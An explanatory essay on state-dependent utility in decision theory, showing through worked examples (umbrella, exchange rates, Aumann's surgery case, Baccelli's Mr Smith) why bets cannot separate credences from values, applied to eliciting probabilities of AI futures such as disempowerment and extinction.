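# State-dependent utility and the limits of separating beliefs from values about AI futures

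## How choices are supposed to reveal beliefs

In decision theory, the study of how people choose or should choose under uncertainty, a person has state-dependent utility when the same prize is worth more to them if the world turns out one way than another. A glass of cold lemonade, for example, is worth more on a hot day than on a cold one. Economists and philosophers often infer how likely a person thinks an event is from what the person would stake on it. This method gives the right answer only if the prize is worth the same to the person whether or not the event happens. People now estimate the probability that advanced AI will cause human extinction or end human control, and few prizes would keep their value in either case.

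### Acts, states and expected utility

A person setting out on a long walk must decide whether to carry an umbrella. The example and its numbers come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*. The two states are rain and no rain, which are mutually exclusive ways the world might turn out that the walker can't control. The two acts are taking the umbrella and leaving it at home. Each act has a consequence in each state, such as getting wet. In *Foundations of Statistics*, the statistician Leonard Savage (1972) counted anything that may happen to the person as a consequence, from money and health to the well-being of others. He identified an act with its consequences, one for each state.

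| | Rain (credence 0.6) | No rain (credence 0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | dry but encumbered: 5 | dry but encumbered: 5 | 5 |
| Leave it at home | wet: 0 | dry and unencumbered: 10 | 4 |

The 0.6 and 0.4 are the walker's credences, or degrees of belief, in rain and no rain. The numbers beside the consequences are utilities, which measure how strongly she prefers one consequence to another. The expected utility of an act is the average utility of its possible consequences, each weighted by her credence in the state in which it occurs. Leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, and taking it has an expected utility of 5, so a walker who maximises expected utility takes the umbrella.

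The sizes of the gaps between utilities matter as well as their order, because they affect which choice has the higher expected utility. If the wet walk has a utility of 2, the encumbered one 4 and the free one 8, the order is unchanged, but leaving the umbrella now has an expected utility of 4.4, against 4 for taking it. Decision theorists measure these gaps with lotteries. If someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and is indifferent between a holiday in Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then her utility for Bangkok is three quarters of the way from her utility for Amsterdam to her utility for Cardiff.

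We can choose any zero point and unit size for a utility scale, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. If we assign Amsterdam 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok gets 0.75; if we instead assign them 1 and 5, Bangkok gets 4. For the same reason, we can't say that one person's utility of 10 equals another person's 10. Credences have fixed ends, 0 for an event the person has ruled out and 1 for one she is certain of, so they are much easier to pass from one person to another.

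### From a bet to a credence

The umbrella example derives the walker's choice from her credences and utilities. The betting approach runs this calculation backwards to infer her credences from her choice. If p is her credence in rain, leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 10 × (1 − p), which is less than the 5 she gets from taking it exactly when p is above 0.5. Anyone who knows her utilities and sees her take the umbrella can conclude that she thinks rain is more likely than not.

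A bet measures belief more precisely. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if it rains tomorrow and nothing otherwise. For someone with credence p in rain, the expected payoff is p × $1 + (1 − p) × $0, or p dollars. If 20 cents is the most she will pay for the ticket, the usual inference is that her credence in rain is 0.2. The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti defined a person's probability for an event as the rate at which they would exchange a sum that depends on the event for a guaranteed one (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability*).

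The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* compares the procedure to weighing. People get a number for the mass of a lump of iron by balancing it against copies of a standard kilogram, not by finding a number inside the iron. Similarly, a person would rather buy a ticket at some prices and rather sell it at others, and the price at which the two balance is supposed to be her credence.

Asking her would be simpler, but Savage found that kind of solution "especially objectionable". He wanted decisions between acts to settle, at least in principle, what a person prefers, without relying on introspection. In *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (2015), the philosopher Jean Baccelli gives a related motive, which is that economists infer beliefs from preferences partly to make sure that the beliefs they find are ones the person is ready to act on.

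Bets are also an imperfect guide to beliefs. A football coach may bet on his team at a very high price to show support, whatever he privately thinks of its chances. A more general problem is that the value of a sum of money depends on how much a person already has. Daniel Bernoulli observed in the eighteenth century that a thousand ducats mean more to a pauper than to a rich man, and he proposed that utility grows with the logarithm of wealth. Suppose someone has exactly £1, thinks rain is as likely as not, and can buy for 40p a ticket that pays £1 if it rains. If she buys it and wins, she has £1.60, with a utility of about 0.47. If she loses, she has 60p, with a utility of about −0.51. The average is −0.02, slightly worse than the 0 she gets by keeping her pound, so she should refuse. An observer who equated money with utility would infer that her credence in rain was below 0.4, when it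 is 0.5.

De Finetti's remedy was to keep the stakes small. The drawback, which the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey pointed out, is that people may not bother about trifles. Ramsey's own method, from 1926, dispenses with money. He began with a proposition that the person does not care about in itself, so that any prize is as good to her if the proposition is true as if it is false. Suppose she prefers prize A to prize B, yet is indifferent between "A if true, B if false" and "B if true, A if false". Her credence in the proposition must then be one half. With a fifty-fifty event in hand Ramsey could measure the gaps in utility between prizes, and from those gaps he could get her credence in anything else. If she is indifferent between having A for certain and a gamble that gives her B if some event X happens and C if it does not, then

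credence in X = [u(A) − u(C)] / [u(B) − u(C)],

where u stands for utility. With utilities of 2 for A, 10 for B and 0 for C, the answer is 0.2. This is the 20-cent ticket again, with utility in place of cents. But the formula puts B at 10 in the very state where X has happened, the only state in which she would receive it, and that figure comes from choices in which X played no part. If X itself changes what B is worth to her, the 0.2 is wrong.

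### What a representation theorem promises

Savage's version, first published in 1954, is the best known. It is a representation theorem, which proves that a person whose preferences obey certain axioms can be described as maximising expected utility, for some probability and some utility. One axiom requires that she can compare any two acts and that her preferences never run in a circle. Another, the sure-thing principle, allows her to ignore any state in which the two acts she is comparing have the same consequence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), the preferences of such a person yield a unique probability for the states, and a utility for the consequences that is unique up to the choice of zero and unit. On the standard reading, the probability represents what she believes and the utility what she wants, and both are derived solely from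 her preferences among acts.

A person's choices between bets can reveal how probable she thinks an event is. Suppose she can choose between $100 if it rains tomorrow and $100 if a fair coin lands heads twice in a row. If she picks the coin, she presumably thinks rain is less likely than two heads, which have a probability of 1/4. If she then prefers the bet on rain to the same bet on three heads in a row, her credence in rain lies between 1/8 and 1/4. Longer runs of tosses can narrow this range as far as anyone likes. Savage's axioms guarantee that her comparisons are consistent and that there are always events fine-grained enough to play the role of the coin tosses.

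Suppose the prize is a free taxi ride home instead of $100. The walker would rather get the ride if it rains than if a single coin lands heads, even though she may think rain is less likely. Say her credence in rain is 0.3, and a ride has a utility of 10 for her in the rain and 1 on a dry evening. The ride that depends on rain has an expected utility of 0.3 × 10 = 3, and the ride that depends on the coin has an expected utility of 0.5 × (0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 1) = 1.85. She picks rain, and an observer who uses the method above wrongly concludes that her credence in rain is more than one half.

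Savage needed to exclude such cases, and two of his axioms partly do so. One requires that learning which state is actual never changes how she ranks the consequences. The other requires that the size of the prize never changes which of two events she would rather bet on. When a natural description of the prizes violates these axioms, the usual advice is to describe them in more detail, so that "a ride in the rain" and "a ride on a dry evening" count as different consequences. But Savage's theorem assumes that she has preferences over every possible assignment of consequences to states, which now includes the impossible case of a ride in the rain on a dry evening.

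The axioms rest on the assumption that utility is state-independent, meaning that a prize is worth the same in every state. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, stresses that no observed choice supports this assumption. The axioms rule out only some kinds of state-dependent utility, so different probabilities can fit the same choices equally well when paired with utilities that vary from state to state. Savage's probability is therefore unique only if we assume that utility does not vary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* mention a separate doubt about whether a probability derived from preferences must be what the person actually believes.

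The assumption is harmless enough for cash bets on rain. A hundred dollars buys about the same things on a wet day as on a dry one, and an error of a percentage point or two in the inferred probability would rarely matter.

### Four futures with AI

During the solar eclipse of August 1999, a man in Britain placed a bet that would have won him a million pounds if the world ended. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites this as a case in which the person would value the payoff differently if the event occurred. Some of the AI outcomes people discuss are of this kind, and four of them will serve as the states from here on.

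In the first, humans keep control: AI systems may be very capable and do most of the work, but people still decide the world's direction. The second is comfortable disempowerment, in which people live on, perhaps in plenty, but have permanently lost control over the future to AI systems. In the third, an AI successor world, AI systems have replaced humans as the world's main inhabitants and decision-makers. The fourth is extinction. States in a decision table must not overlap, and a world in which AI systems outlive the last human would fit both the third and the fourth. When all four appear in one table, extinction therefore means that humans die out and no AI civilisation follows them, although the word ordinarily covers any future without living humans. The four omit some possibilities, such as miserable disempowerment, but they are enough to show the difficulty, because a dollar, a house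 or a reputation for good forecasting could be worth very different amounts in each.

Savage thought of consequences as states of the person, which she cares about, and of states of the world as the things she is unsure of. Hardly anyone cares about rain except for how it affects their plans, whereas extinction is both what a person is unsure of and what she cares about most.

Separating beliefs from values matters when different people supply them. A person making her own decisions may often have no need to separate them, since her choices come from both together. But a government that wants to regulate AI may ask researchers how likely a loss of control is, while it takes the judgement of how bad that would be from its voters or makes that judgement itself. Suppose a rule would lower the government's utility by 1 unit and would certainly prevent an outcome that the government rates 50 units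 worse than the alternative. The rule is worth adopting if the chance of that outcome without the rule is above 1 in 50. The researchers' job is to estimate that chance. They have no special standing to decide how bad the outcome is, and the government could not use their utilities anyway, because utilities do not carry over from one person to another.

The arrangement breaks down if the researchers' number already reflects their own values. Baccelli describes a case with the same structure, in which someone who needs to predict an election in a remote country consults a local expert. The expert believes that a certain candidate will win, but she also thinks his victory would be such an irreversible disaster for her country that no payoff would matter to her if it happened. She would therefore pay nothing for a ticket that pays out if he wins, even though she expects him to. Anyone who inferred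 her beliefs from her bets would conclude that the candidate had no chance. A researcher who expects extinction could be in the same position with a ticket that pays out on extinction. The more she thought extinction would reduce the value of money, the less she would pay for the ticket.

Governments mostly ask researchers for a probability of extinction, not a bet, so a researcher who answers "10 percent" has staked nothing. Whether her answer measures belief alone depends on what the 10 percent means. De Finetti defined a probability as the rate at which a person would exchange a sure sum for one that depends on the event. By that definition, her answer depends on what money would be worth to her if extinction happened. Anyone who uses another definition has to say what the number means and how it could be checked.

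## Why the same choices fit many probabilities

A single bet can mislead an observer about a person's beliefs if he does not know what the prize is worth to her in each state. Even a complete record of her choices, with her preference between every pair of acts, does not solve this problem, because it fits almost any set of credences as long as the observer adjusts her utilities in each state to match.

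### The rescaling argument

The proof takes only a few lines. Suppose that credences P and a utility U represent a person's preferences. The expected utility of an act f is then the sum, over all states s, of the products

P(s) × U(f(s)),

where f(s) is the consequence of the act in state s. Take any other probabilities Q that are zero in the same states as P. In each of the remaining states, define a new utility V_s by stretching or shrinking the old one:

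V_s(x) = [P(s) / Q(s)] × U(x).

The product for each state is now

Q(s) × V_s(f(s)) = Q(s) × [P(s) / Q(s)] × U(f(s)) = P(s) × U(f(s)).

Q(s) cancels, so every product of probability and utility is the same as before. Every act therefore has the same expected utility and the same rank. A person with credences Q and utilities V_s makes the same choices as a person with credences P and utility U.

The walker with the umbrella had a credence of 0.6 in rain. Let Q assign 0.3 to rain and 0.7 to no rain. Her utilities in the rain then double, because 0.6/0.3 = 2, and her utilities in dry weather shrink to 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57, of their old values. Taking the umbrella now has a utility of 10 in the rain and about 2.86 in the dry, so its expected utility is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2.86 = 5. Leaving it at home has a utility of 0 in the rain and about 5.71 in the dry, so its expected utility is 4. Both totals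 are the same as before. She would therefore take the umbrella whether she thinks rain is likely, or thinks it is unlikely but cares more about what happens to her when it rains.

Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, mention as a familiar fact that a person who puts a high value on what happens in some state may think the state likely or may attach a high utility to it. Karni (2008), in *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*, gives the proof for infinitely many states and draws the stronger conclusion that, even if a person's beliefs take the form of probabilities and her choices obey every axiom, no choice she makes can test whether the probabilities in the standard theorem are the ones she holds.

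An observer can also add any constant to all of a person's utilities in one state without changing her predicted choices. If every outcome for her under AI rule became 1,000 units worse, the expected utility of every act would fall by 1,000 times her credence in AI rule, so the acts would keep their ranking. Dreading AI rule therefore does not in itself affect how much she will bet on it. It would change her bets only if it also changed how much the difference between winning and losing matters to her in that state.

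The proof left zero probabilities unchanged, but Baccelli (2021) shows in *Expected Utility in 3D* that an observer can reassign those too. If a state has probability zero, nothing that happens in it affects the person's choices. The same is true if the state has a positive probability but all prizes are equally good to her in it, as with the election expert who would not care about any payoff if the wrong candidate won. Her choices therefore require only that a state's probability be above 0 if some prize there makes a difference to them, and below 1 if none does.

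### A ticket on comfortable disempowerment

Suppose a person thinks that only two of the four AI futures are possible: K, in which humans keep control, and D, comfortable disempowerment. She will pay at most 20 cents for a ticket that pays $1 in D and nothing in K. To keep the timing simple, suppose she settles the whole bet afterwards, so the ticket makes her 80 cents richer in D and 20 cents poorer in K. The stakes are small enough that, within a given state, each cent is worth about the same to her.

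Write c for the price in dollars, and m_D and m_K for the marginal value of money in the two states, which is how much one more dollar is worth to her there. Buying the ticket gains her (1 − c) × m_D units of utility in D and costs her c × m_K units in K. At the highest price she will pay, the expected gain equals the expected loss:

P(D) × (1 − c) × m_D = P(K) × c × m_K.

Dividing both sides by P(K) × (1 − c) × m_D gives

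P(D) / P(K) = [c / (1 − c)] × (m_K / m_D).

The first factor on the right comes from her bet, and at a price of 20 cents it is 0.2/0.8, or 1/4. The second factor compares the value of a dollar in the two states, and the bet contains no information about it. The table sets the value of a dollar in K at 1 and shows what her credence in D must be for different values of a dollar in D.

| Value of a dollar in D | Credence in D | Credence × value in D | Credence × value in K |
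|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 1/2 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| 1/10 | 0.71 | 0.07 | 0.29 |

The usual inference that her credence is 0.20 is right only if a dollar is worth the same to her in both states. If it is worth half as much in D, she thinks the chance of disempowerment is one in three, and if it is worth a tenth as much, she thinks disempowerment is more likely than not. In each row the product for D is a quarter of the product for K, apart from rounding, so all four versions of her would pay at most 20 cents. She may know which row describes her, but an observer can't find out by offering her more tickets on D.

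Larger bets can show how quickly extra money loses its value to her within each state, for example that in D she would be indifferent between $40 for certain and a fair coin toss for $100. Except in null states, choices reveal how a person ranks the prizes in each state, how the gaps between them compare, and how averse she is to risk. For most purposes, decision theorists want no more than this from a measure of utility. But her choices reveal almost nothing about her credences, because inferring those requires knowing how the value to her of a dollar in one state compares with its value in another. Baccelli calls attention to this asymmetry.

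People who bet very differently may therefore have the same beliefs. Suppose one person will pay at most 1 cent for the ticket, a second at most 20 cents and a third at most 60 cents. All three could think D and K are equally likely. A dollar in D would then be worth 1/99 as much as a dollar in K to the first, a quarter as much to the second and one and a half times as much to the third. Baccelli states the general result that an observer could assign the same credences to everyone who obeys the axioms and explain all the differences in their choices by their utilities.

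### Dollars and yen

An example from *State-Dependent Utilities* (1990), by Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane of Carnegie Mellon University, shows the problem with favoring 0.20 because it gives a dollar the same value in every state. A person is unsure whether a dollar will be worth 100, 125 or 150 yen, and these three exchange rates are the states. In each state, her utility rises in proportion to the money she receives. She is indifferent between three tickets, each paying $1 at a different rate and nothing at the other two. If a dollar has the same utility for her at every rate, her credence in each rate must be 1/3.

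Now suppose an observer offers her the same kind of bets in yen. Each of three tickets pays 100 yen at a different exchange rate. The payout is worth a dollar at a rate of 100, 80 cents at 125, and about 67 cents at 150. Since she values a dollar ticket equally at each rate, she values the three yen tickets in the proportions 1 to 0.8 to 0.67. If the observer assumes yen have the same utility at every rate, the observer must attribute these proportions to her credences. Dividing each number by the sum of all three, about 2.47, gives the last column of the table.

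| Yen per dollar | Value of 100 yen | Credence if dollars are constant | Credence if yen are constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $1.00 | 0.3333 | 0.4054 |
| 125 | $0.80 | 0.3333 | 0.3243 |
| 150 | $0.67 | 0.3333 | 0.2703 |

A ticket that pays $1 if the exchange rate is 125 yen to the dollar is the same as a ticket that pays 125 yen at that rate, and the person treats them alike. Her preferences satisfy every axiom of the standard representation theorems whether the observer describes the prizes in dollars or in yen. Each description yields a single set of probabilities, but the two sets differ, even though she has not changed her mind about anything. At most one set can be her credences, and possibly neither is, because the value she puts on both currencies may vary with the rate.

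Watching her learn does not reveal which probabilities are hers either. Suppose she finds out that the rate will not be 150. An observer who started from the dollar probabilities now gives each remaining rate a probability of 1/2, while one who started from the yen probabilities gives 0.56 to a rate of 100 and 0.44 to a rate of 125. Both predict the same choices from her, because on the yen reading a dollar is worth 1.25 times as much to her at a rate of 125 as at a rate of 100, which exactly makes up for the lower probability. Karni and Schmeidler (1991) observe in *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities* that such pairs predict the same choices in general.

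An older argument for treating betting odds as beliefs is that someone whose odds break the rules of probability will accept a set of bets on which she is certain to lose. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane discuss this argument in *When Fair Betting Odds Are Not Degrees of Belief* (1990). Fair odds are the odds at which a person would take either side of a bet. The argument gives her a reason to keep her fair odds consistent, but each column of the table adds up to 1, so both are consistent in this sense, and consistent odds may still differ from her credences.

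### What the axioms do guarantee

Savage used his third and fourth postulates to guard against prizes whose value depends on the state. The third concerns the order of any two consequences, x and y, given any event E that is not null. If a person prefers x to y outright, she must also prefer x to y when the choice makes a difference only if E happens, and vice versa.

Savage (1972) tests the third postulate on someone going on a picnic who can afford either a bathing suit or a tennis racket. She prefers the bathing suit, but would prefer the racket if she learned that the picnic was not going to be near water. This seems to violate the postulate. Savage replies that the real consequences are experiences, not the ownership of a racket. They include a refreshing swim with friends, or sitting on a beach with a new racket while the friends swim, and he thinks no news about the location would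 change how she ranks them. An AI example would be someone who would rather have a seat in parliament than a sailing boat, but would take the boat if parliament no longer decided anything.

Under the fourth postulate, changing the prizes must not change which event the person bets on. Suppose she prefers x to y and x′ to y′. If she would rather bet on event F than on event G when winning gives her x and losing gives her y, then she must also prefer to bet on F when winning gives her x′ and losing gives her y′.

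Karni and Schmeidler illustrate a failure of this postulate with life insurance. A man is as likely to live as to die. His utility equals the number of dollars he has if he lives, and the square root of that number if he dies. Event F has a probability of 1/20 and can happen only if he lives. Event G has a probability of 1/3 and can happen only if he dies. If the prize is $100, betting on F has an expected utility of 100/20 = 5 and betting on G has an expected utility of 10/3, or about 3.3, so he bets on F. If the prize is $25, the expected utilities are 1.25 for F and about 1.67 for G, so he bets on G. An observer who used his bets to infer which event he thinks more likely would reach opposite conclusions at the two prizes. The man still satisfies the third postulate, because he prefers more money to less whether he lives or dies.

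The two postulates therefore exclude real cases. If a person satisfies them along with the other axioms, her utilities in any two non-null states differ at most by a positive multiplier and an added constant, but the multiplier alone is enough for the rescaling argument. Suppose every sum of money were worth a tenth as much to the ticket buyer in D as in K. She would rank the sums in the same order in both states, and changing the prize would never change which event she bet on. Her choices would satisfy both postulates, yet the usual method would put her credence in D at 0.20 when it was 0.71.

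Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann's *A Definition of Subjective Probability* (1963) uses a different framework, in which an act gives a person a lottery with known chances, such as a spin of a roulette wheel, in each state. One assumption, called monotonicity in the prizes, is that replacing the lottery in one state with a lottery she likes better never makes an act worse. She must therefore rank lotteries the same way in every non-null state. Because her preferences between lotteries reveal the relative size of the gaps between utilities, this one assumption keeps both the order of the prizes and the relative size of those gaps the same across these states. Like Savage's two assumptions, it still allows prizes to matter more in one state than in another, since someone who prefers $50 for certain to a 40 percent chance of $100 will still prefer it if every sum of money is worth a tenth as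 much to her.

These axioms establish state-independent preference, meaning that the person ranks prizes, and gambles over prizes, in the same way whichever state she is in. State-independent utility is the further claim that a given prize is worth the same amount to her in every state. State-independent preferences guarantee that some representation with state-independent utility exists, but not that it is the true one. Baccelli concludes that, even when someone satisfies all of Savage's axioms, an observer can't infer that she thinks one event more likely than another.

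The further claim is that an act that yields the same prize in every state also yields the same utility in every state. Karni (1996) calls this a "tacit convention" in *Probabilities and Beliefs*. The exchange-rate example shows that it can't hold for every description of the prizes. Receiving $1 at every rate and receiving 100 yen at every rate are both constant acts in Savage's sense, but at most one of them can have the same utility in every state.

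Stricter axioms of the same type would not help, because two people with the same preferences between acts either both satisfy or both violate any axiom about those preferences. The difficulty also doesn't depend on expected utility. Baccelli notes that most of economists' theories of people who violate expected utility contain Savage's third and fourth postulates or close variants of them. Ramsey's method has the same problem, unless the same prize can never occur in two different states, in which case the question can't be stated within it.

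Savage's axioms also allow probabilities to depend on what the person does. Suppose a manager believes that working hard on a project raises the chance of a profit by enough to add 1 unit to her expected utility, but that the effort itself lowers it by 1 unit. She ranks the project exactly as she would if she didn't mind the effort and thought it had no effect on the chance of a profit. Baccelli shows that such effects can cancel without violating any of the axioms, so another range of probabilities fits the same choices.

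### Whether simplicity can settle it

A defender of the usual method could reply that constant utility is the simplest assumption. When several theories fit their data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, and the defender could argue that we should interpret a person's choices the same way.

Several candidates for the prize with constant utility may be equally simple. Assuming constant utility for dollars is no simpler than assuming it for yen. In the AI case, suppose that the world economy would be ten times as large in D as in K. An observer could assume constant utility for a dollar, or for a fixed share of world output, on the grounds that people care about how much they have compared with others. A share worth $1 in K would be worth $10 in D. The ticket buyer values a dollar delivered only in D at a quarter of a dollar delivered only in K, so she values the share delivered only in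 D at 2.5 times the share delivered only in K. If the share has constant utility, her credence in D is 2.5/3.5, or 0.71. If the dollar does, it is 0.20. To choose between them, the observer has to know whether she cares about absolute or relative wealth in a world run by AI systems, and cannot learn this from her bets on D.

Baccelli also grants that simplicity is a good reason to keep an assumption that fits the evidence slightly badly if it is central to a theory. But here the rival representations fit the evidence equally well, so assuming constant utility means making a claim about the person's mind that her choices can't confirm or refute. The assumption isn't central to economics either. Insurance economists routinely let the value of money depend on a person's health, and constant utility is indispensable only for inferring beliefs from bets.

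Baccelli's answer is convincing about choices, but constant utility can still be a good guess, as it is for cash bets on rain. Our knowledge of shops and weather supports that guess, and its simplicity adds little. An observer has no similar reason to assume constant utility for bets on D, because a lasting loss of human control might change what money can buy, what people want to buy and whether anyone respects their property.

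### Choosing a probability by convention

Economists sometimes need a definite probability even if it doesn't measure belief. Karni and Schmeidler propose one for people whose utility depends on the state. They rescale the utilities so that, at the person's current wealth, one more dollar adds 1 unit of utility in every state. They then use the probabilities that, together with those utilities, fit the person's choices. For the ticket buyer this gives 0.20 whichever row of the table describes her.

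The conventional probability is useful for predicting what the ticket buyer will buy. The economist Kenneth Arrow showed that a person who dislikes risk will still put some money into a risky asset if its expected return is higher than that of a safe one. Suppose the ticket buyer's true credence in D is 0.33 and someone offers her the ticket for 25 cents. Its expected return is about 8 cents, yet she refuses it because the dollar would come when she had less use for it. The conventional probability of 0.20 gives an expected return of −5 cents, so it correctly predicts her refusal. Karni and Schmeidler prove that Arrow's result holds in general for probabilities chosen in this way. They also stress that these probabilities need not represent what the person believes.

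For the man with life insurance, the probability the convention gives can differ widely from his credence. His credence that he will live is 0.5. If he has $1, one more dollar is worth twice as much to him if he lives as if he dies, and the convention gives a probability of 0.67 that he will live. If he has $4, one more dollar is worth four times as much, and the probability rises to 0.80, even though his beliefs about his health are the same. Another convention that Karni and Schmeidler mention sets the utility of the worst prize at 0 and the best at 1 in every state. With prizes from $0 to $100, it gives a probability of 0.91.

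In *A Weak System of Axioms for "Rational" Behavior and the Nonseparability of Utility from Prior* (1987), the statistician Herman Rubin started from weaker axioms than Savage's and showed that a person who obeys them still maximises a weighted sum of her utilities in the different states. The weights need not be probabilities, because the axioms do not separate how likely a state is from how much the prizes matter in it. Whether or not they are probabilities, she should choose the act with the largest sum.

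Other people who rely on her beliefs can make mistakes, even if they only want to predict what she will do. Karni gives the example of an insurer whose customer can reduce the risk of a loss by taking care. The insurer may have probabilities and utilities that fit all of her choices so far and still misjudge how she will respond once new information about the risk arrives and the policy has to change. It could then offer her a policy that she would gladly accept but that gives her too little reason to take the care the insurer is counting on.

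## How the value of a prize can change with the outcome

The rescaling argument matters in practice because a prize can be worth more in some states than in others. The mathematician Robert Aumann gave Savage an example in a letter that the economist Jacques Drèze later published as *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (1987). A man's wife is gravely ill and must have an operation that will either cure her or kill her. An observer tries to learn from the man's bets how likely he thinks she is to survive, but the value of a prize to him plainly depends on whether she does. Savage admitted in their correspondence that the problem was serious, but he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along", as Tsakas (2023) reports in *Belief identification by proxy*.

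### Mr Smith's bets

Baccelli makes the husband, Mr Smith, a surgeon who knows the procedure. His wife might base her decision about the operation on his opinion, so she asks a decision theorist to find out what he thinks by letting him bet. The prizes range from $0 to $100. If she lives, x dollars have a utility of x for him. If she dies, their utility depends on how he reacts to her death, and Baccelli considers four possibilities.

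| Reaction to her death | Utility of x dollars if she dies | His credence that she will die | Credence his bets suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | √x | 1/2 | 1/11 with $100 prizes, 1/3 with $4 prizes |
| Ascetic | −x | 1/3 | lower than for an impossible event |
| Devastated | the same for every x | 1/2 | 0 |
| Downhearted | x/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

The cautious husband would drop all his ambitious projects and take fewer risks with money without his wife's support. His utilities are the same as those of the man with life insurance, so he too will sometimes switch his bet from one event to another when the size of the prize changes. This violates Savage's fourth postulate, so the observer can't consistently rank events by likelihood from his bets. A prize of x dollars is √x times as valuable to Smith if his wife lives as if she dies, so the observer infers a credence of 1/(1 + √x) that she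 will die. This equals his true credence of 1/2 only when the prize is $1.

Baccelli points out that the cautious husband is not irrational. The postulate requires a person to have the same attitude to risk in every state, but a widower who becomes more careful has not contradicted himself. Savage's method allows any attitude to risk that stays the same across states, whereas de Finetti's worked only for people who are neutral about risk.

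If his wife died, the ascetic husband would give up worldly concerns for prayer and meditation, and every extra dollar would be a burden. He would still rather have more money for certain, because with a 2/3 chance that she survives, the expected utility of x extra dollars is 2/3 × x − 1/3 × x = x/3. But a ticket that pays $1 if she dies has an expected utility of −1/3, so he would prefer a ticket on something impossible, which is worth 0. An observer who went by his bets would conclude that he thinks her death less likely than an event that can't happen. Scaled to add up to 1, the numbers inferred from his bets would be 2 for her survival and −1 for her death, which are not probabilities.

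Changing the size of the prize never changes which event the ascetic bets on, so he satisfies the fourth postulate. He violates the third, because he prefers $1 to nothing overall but not if she dies. Baccelli compares the third postulate to a rule that a society may prefer one thing to another only if all its members do.

If his wife died, the downhearted husband would carry on with his life but enjoy everything half as much. A ticket that pays $1 if she lives therefore has an expected utility of 1/2 for him, and one that pays $1 if she dies has 1/4. The observer concludes that he thinks she is twice as likely to live as to die, when he thinks the chances are equal. Further bets wouldn't reveal the mistake, because he satisfies all of Savage's postulates. His wife would go into the operation believing that a surgeon had put her chance of survival at two in three.

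Tsakas gives an example involving insurance. A woman's husband has a neurological disease that has left him completely paralysed, and he may or may not recover within a year. She is indifferent between buying and not buying a policy that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he does not recover. If money is worth the same to her either way, her credence in his recovery is 0.90. But she would enjoy money more if she could spend it with him in good health. If a dollar is worth half as much to her while he is paralysed, her indifference implies a credence of 0.82. If the cost of nursing him made a dollar worth twice as much to her while he is paralysed, her indifference would imply a credence of 0.95.

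### Events on which no prize matters

Smith, the devastated husband, is in the same position as the election expert, because no sum of money would matter to him if his wife died. He too satisfies all the postulates. A ticket that pays out if she dies is worth nothing to him, however large the prize, so Savage's method gives her death a probability of zero, even though he thinks she is as likely to die as to live.

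Her death is therefore a null event for him. Baccelli distinguishes two reasons why an event can be null. An event is cognitively null if the person gives it a probability of zero. It is conatively null ("conative" means having to do with wanting) if all prizes are equally good to the person should it happen. An event can be null for both reasons, and an observer can't tell from choices alone which applies. Savage assumes that all null events are cognitively null.

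Savage recognized that indifference could explain the extreme case in which no prize matters in any state. He found it unnatural to conclude that such a person thinks everything virtually impossible, and more sensible to conclude that "the person simply doesn't care what happens to him". He excluded this case with a fifth postulate, which requires that at least one consequence be better than another. Baccelli objects that someone can be just as indifferent within a single event. A postulate excluding that would be too strong, because it would forbid people to assign zero probability to anything that could conceivably happen.

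Even if we include the conative cases, we can infer from a person's choices that her credence in an event is above zero if she cares which prize she gets when it happens. The downhearted Smith will pay something for a ticket that pays out if his wife dies, so he must think she might die. Baccelli finds no other conclusion about beliefs that holds in all four cases.

People's choices can contradict what they say about AI, even when those choices show only that a credence is above zero. If someone claims to be certain of extinction by 2040 but pays into a pension only because she wants the money in 2050, her credence in survival is above zero. Likewise, someone who calls an AI takeover impossible but buys a remote farm solely as a refuge from one has a credence in takeover above zero. We can't tell from either choice whether the credence is 1 percent or 60 percent.

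### Which AI outcomes resemble which husband

Extinction resembles the devastated husband's case because the size of a payment in that state makes no difference to the bettor. Smith would be alive but have no use for his money, whereas a person who dies with everyone else can't have any. Suppose that a person bets as if human control were four times as likely as comfortable disempowerment, that a dollar is worth the same to her in both, and that no payment matters to her after extinction. Her bets would fit credences in control, disempowerment and extinction of 0.8, 0.2 and 0, but also 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5, or 0.08, 0.02 and 0.9.

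The match depends on what the prizes are. Money that arrives before the extinction can still be spent, and a person might care about things she would not be there to see, such as the survival of an archive of human culture or of other animals. If she would give up something to protect the archive in case humans die out, extinction is not null for her, and her choices show that she assigns it some probability. Savage remarked that total indifference is easier to imagine when the range of consequences is narrow, and the range is narrow when the prizes are only sums of money.

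The devastated husband also differs only in degree from a very downhearted one. Suppose someone thinks extinction is as likely as survival, but a dollar would be worth a hundredth as much to her if extinction happened, perhaps because she might outlive most people by a few weeks. An observer would infer from her bets that her credence in extinction is about 1 percent. As the value of the dollar falls towards zero, so does the inferred credence. The proposed remedies help least when the dollar would be worth nothing. Baccelli (2019) assessed ways of recovering beliefs from choices, but assumed that there were no null events because the solutions he examined made no significant progress on them.

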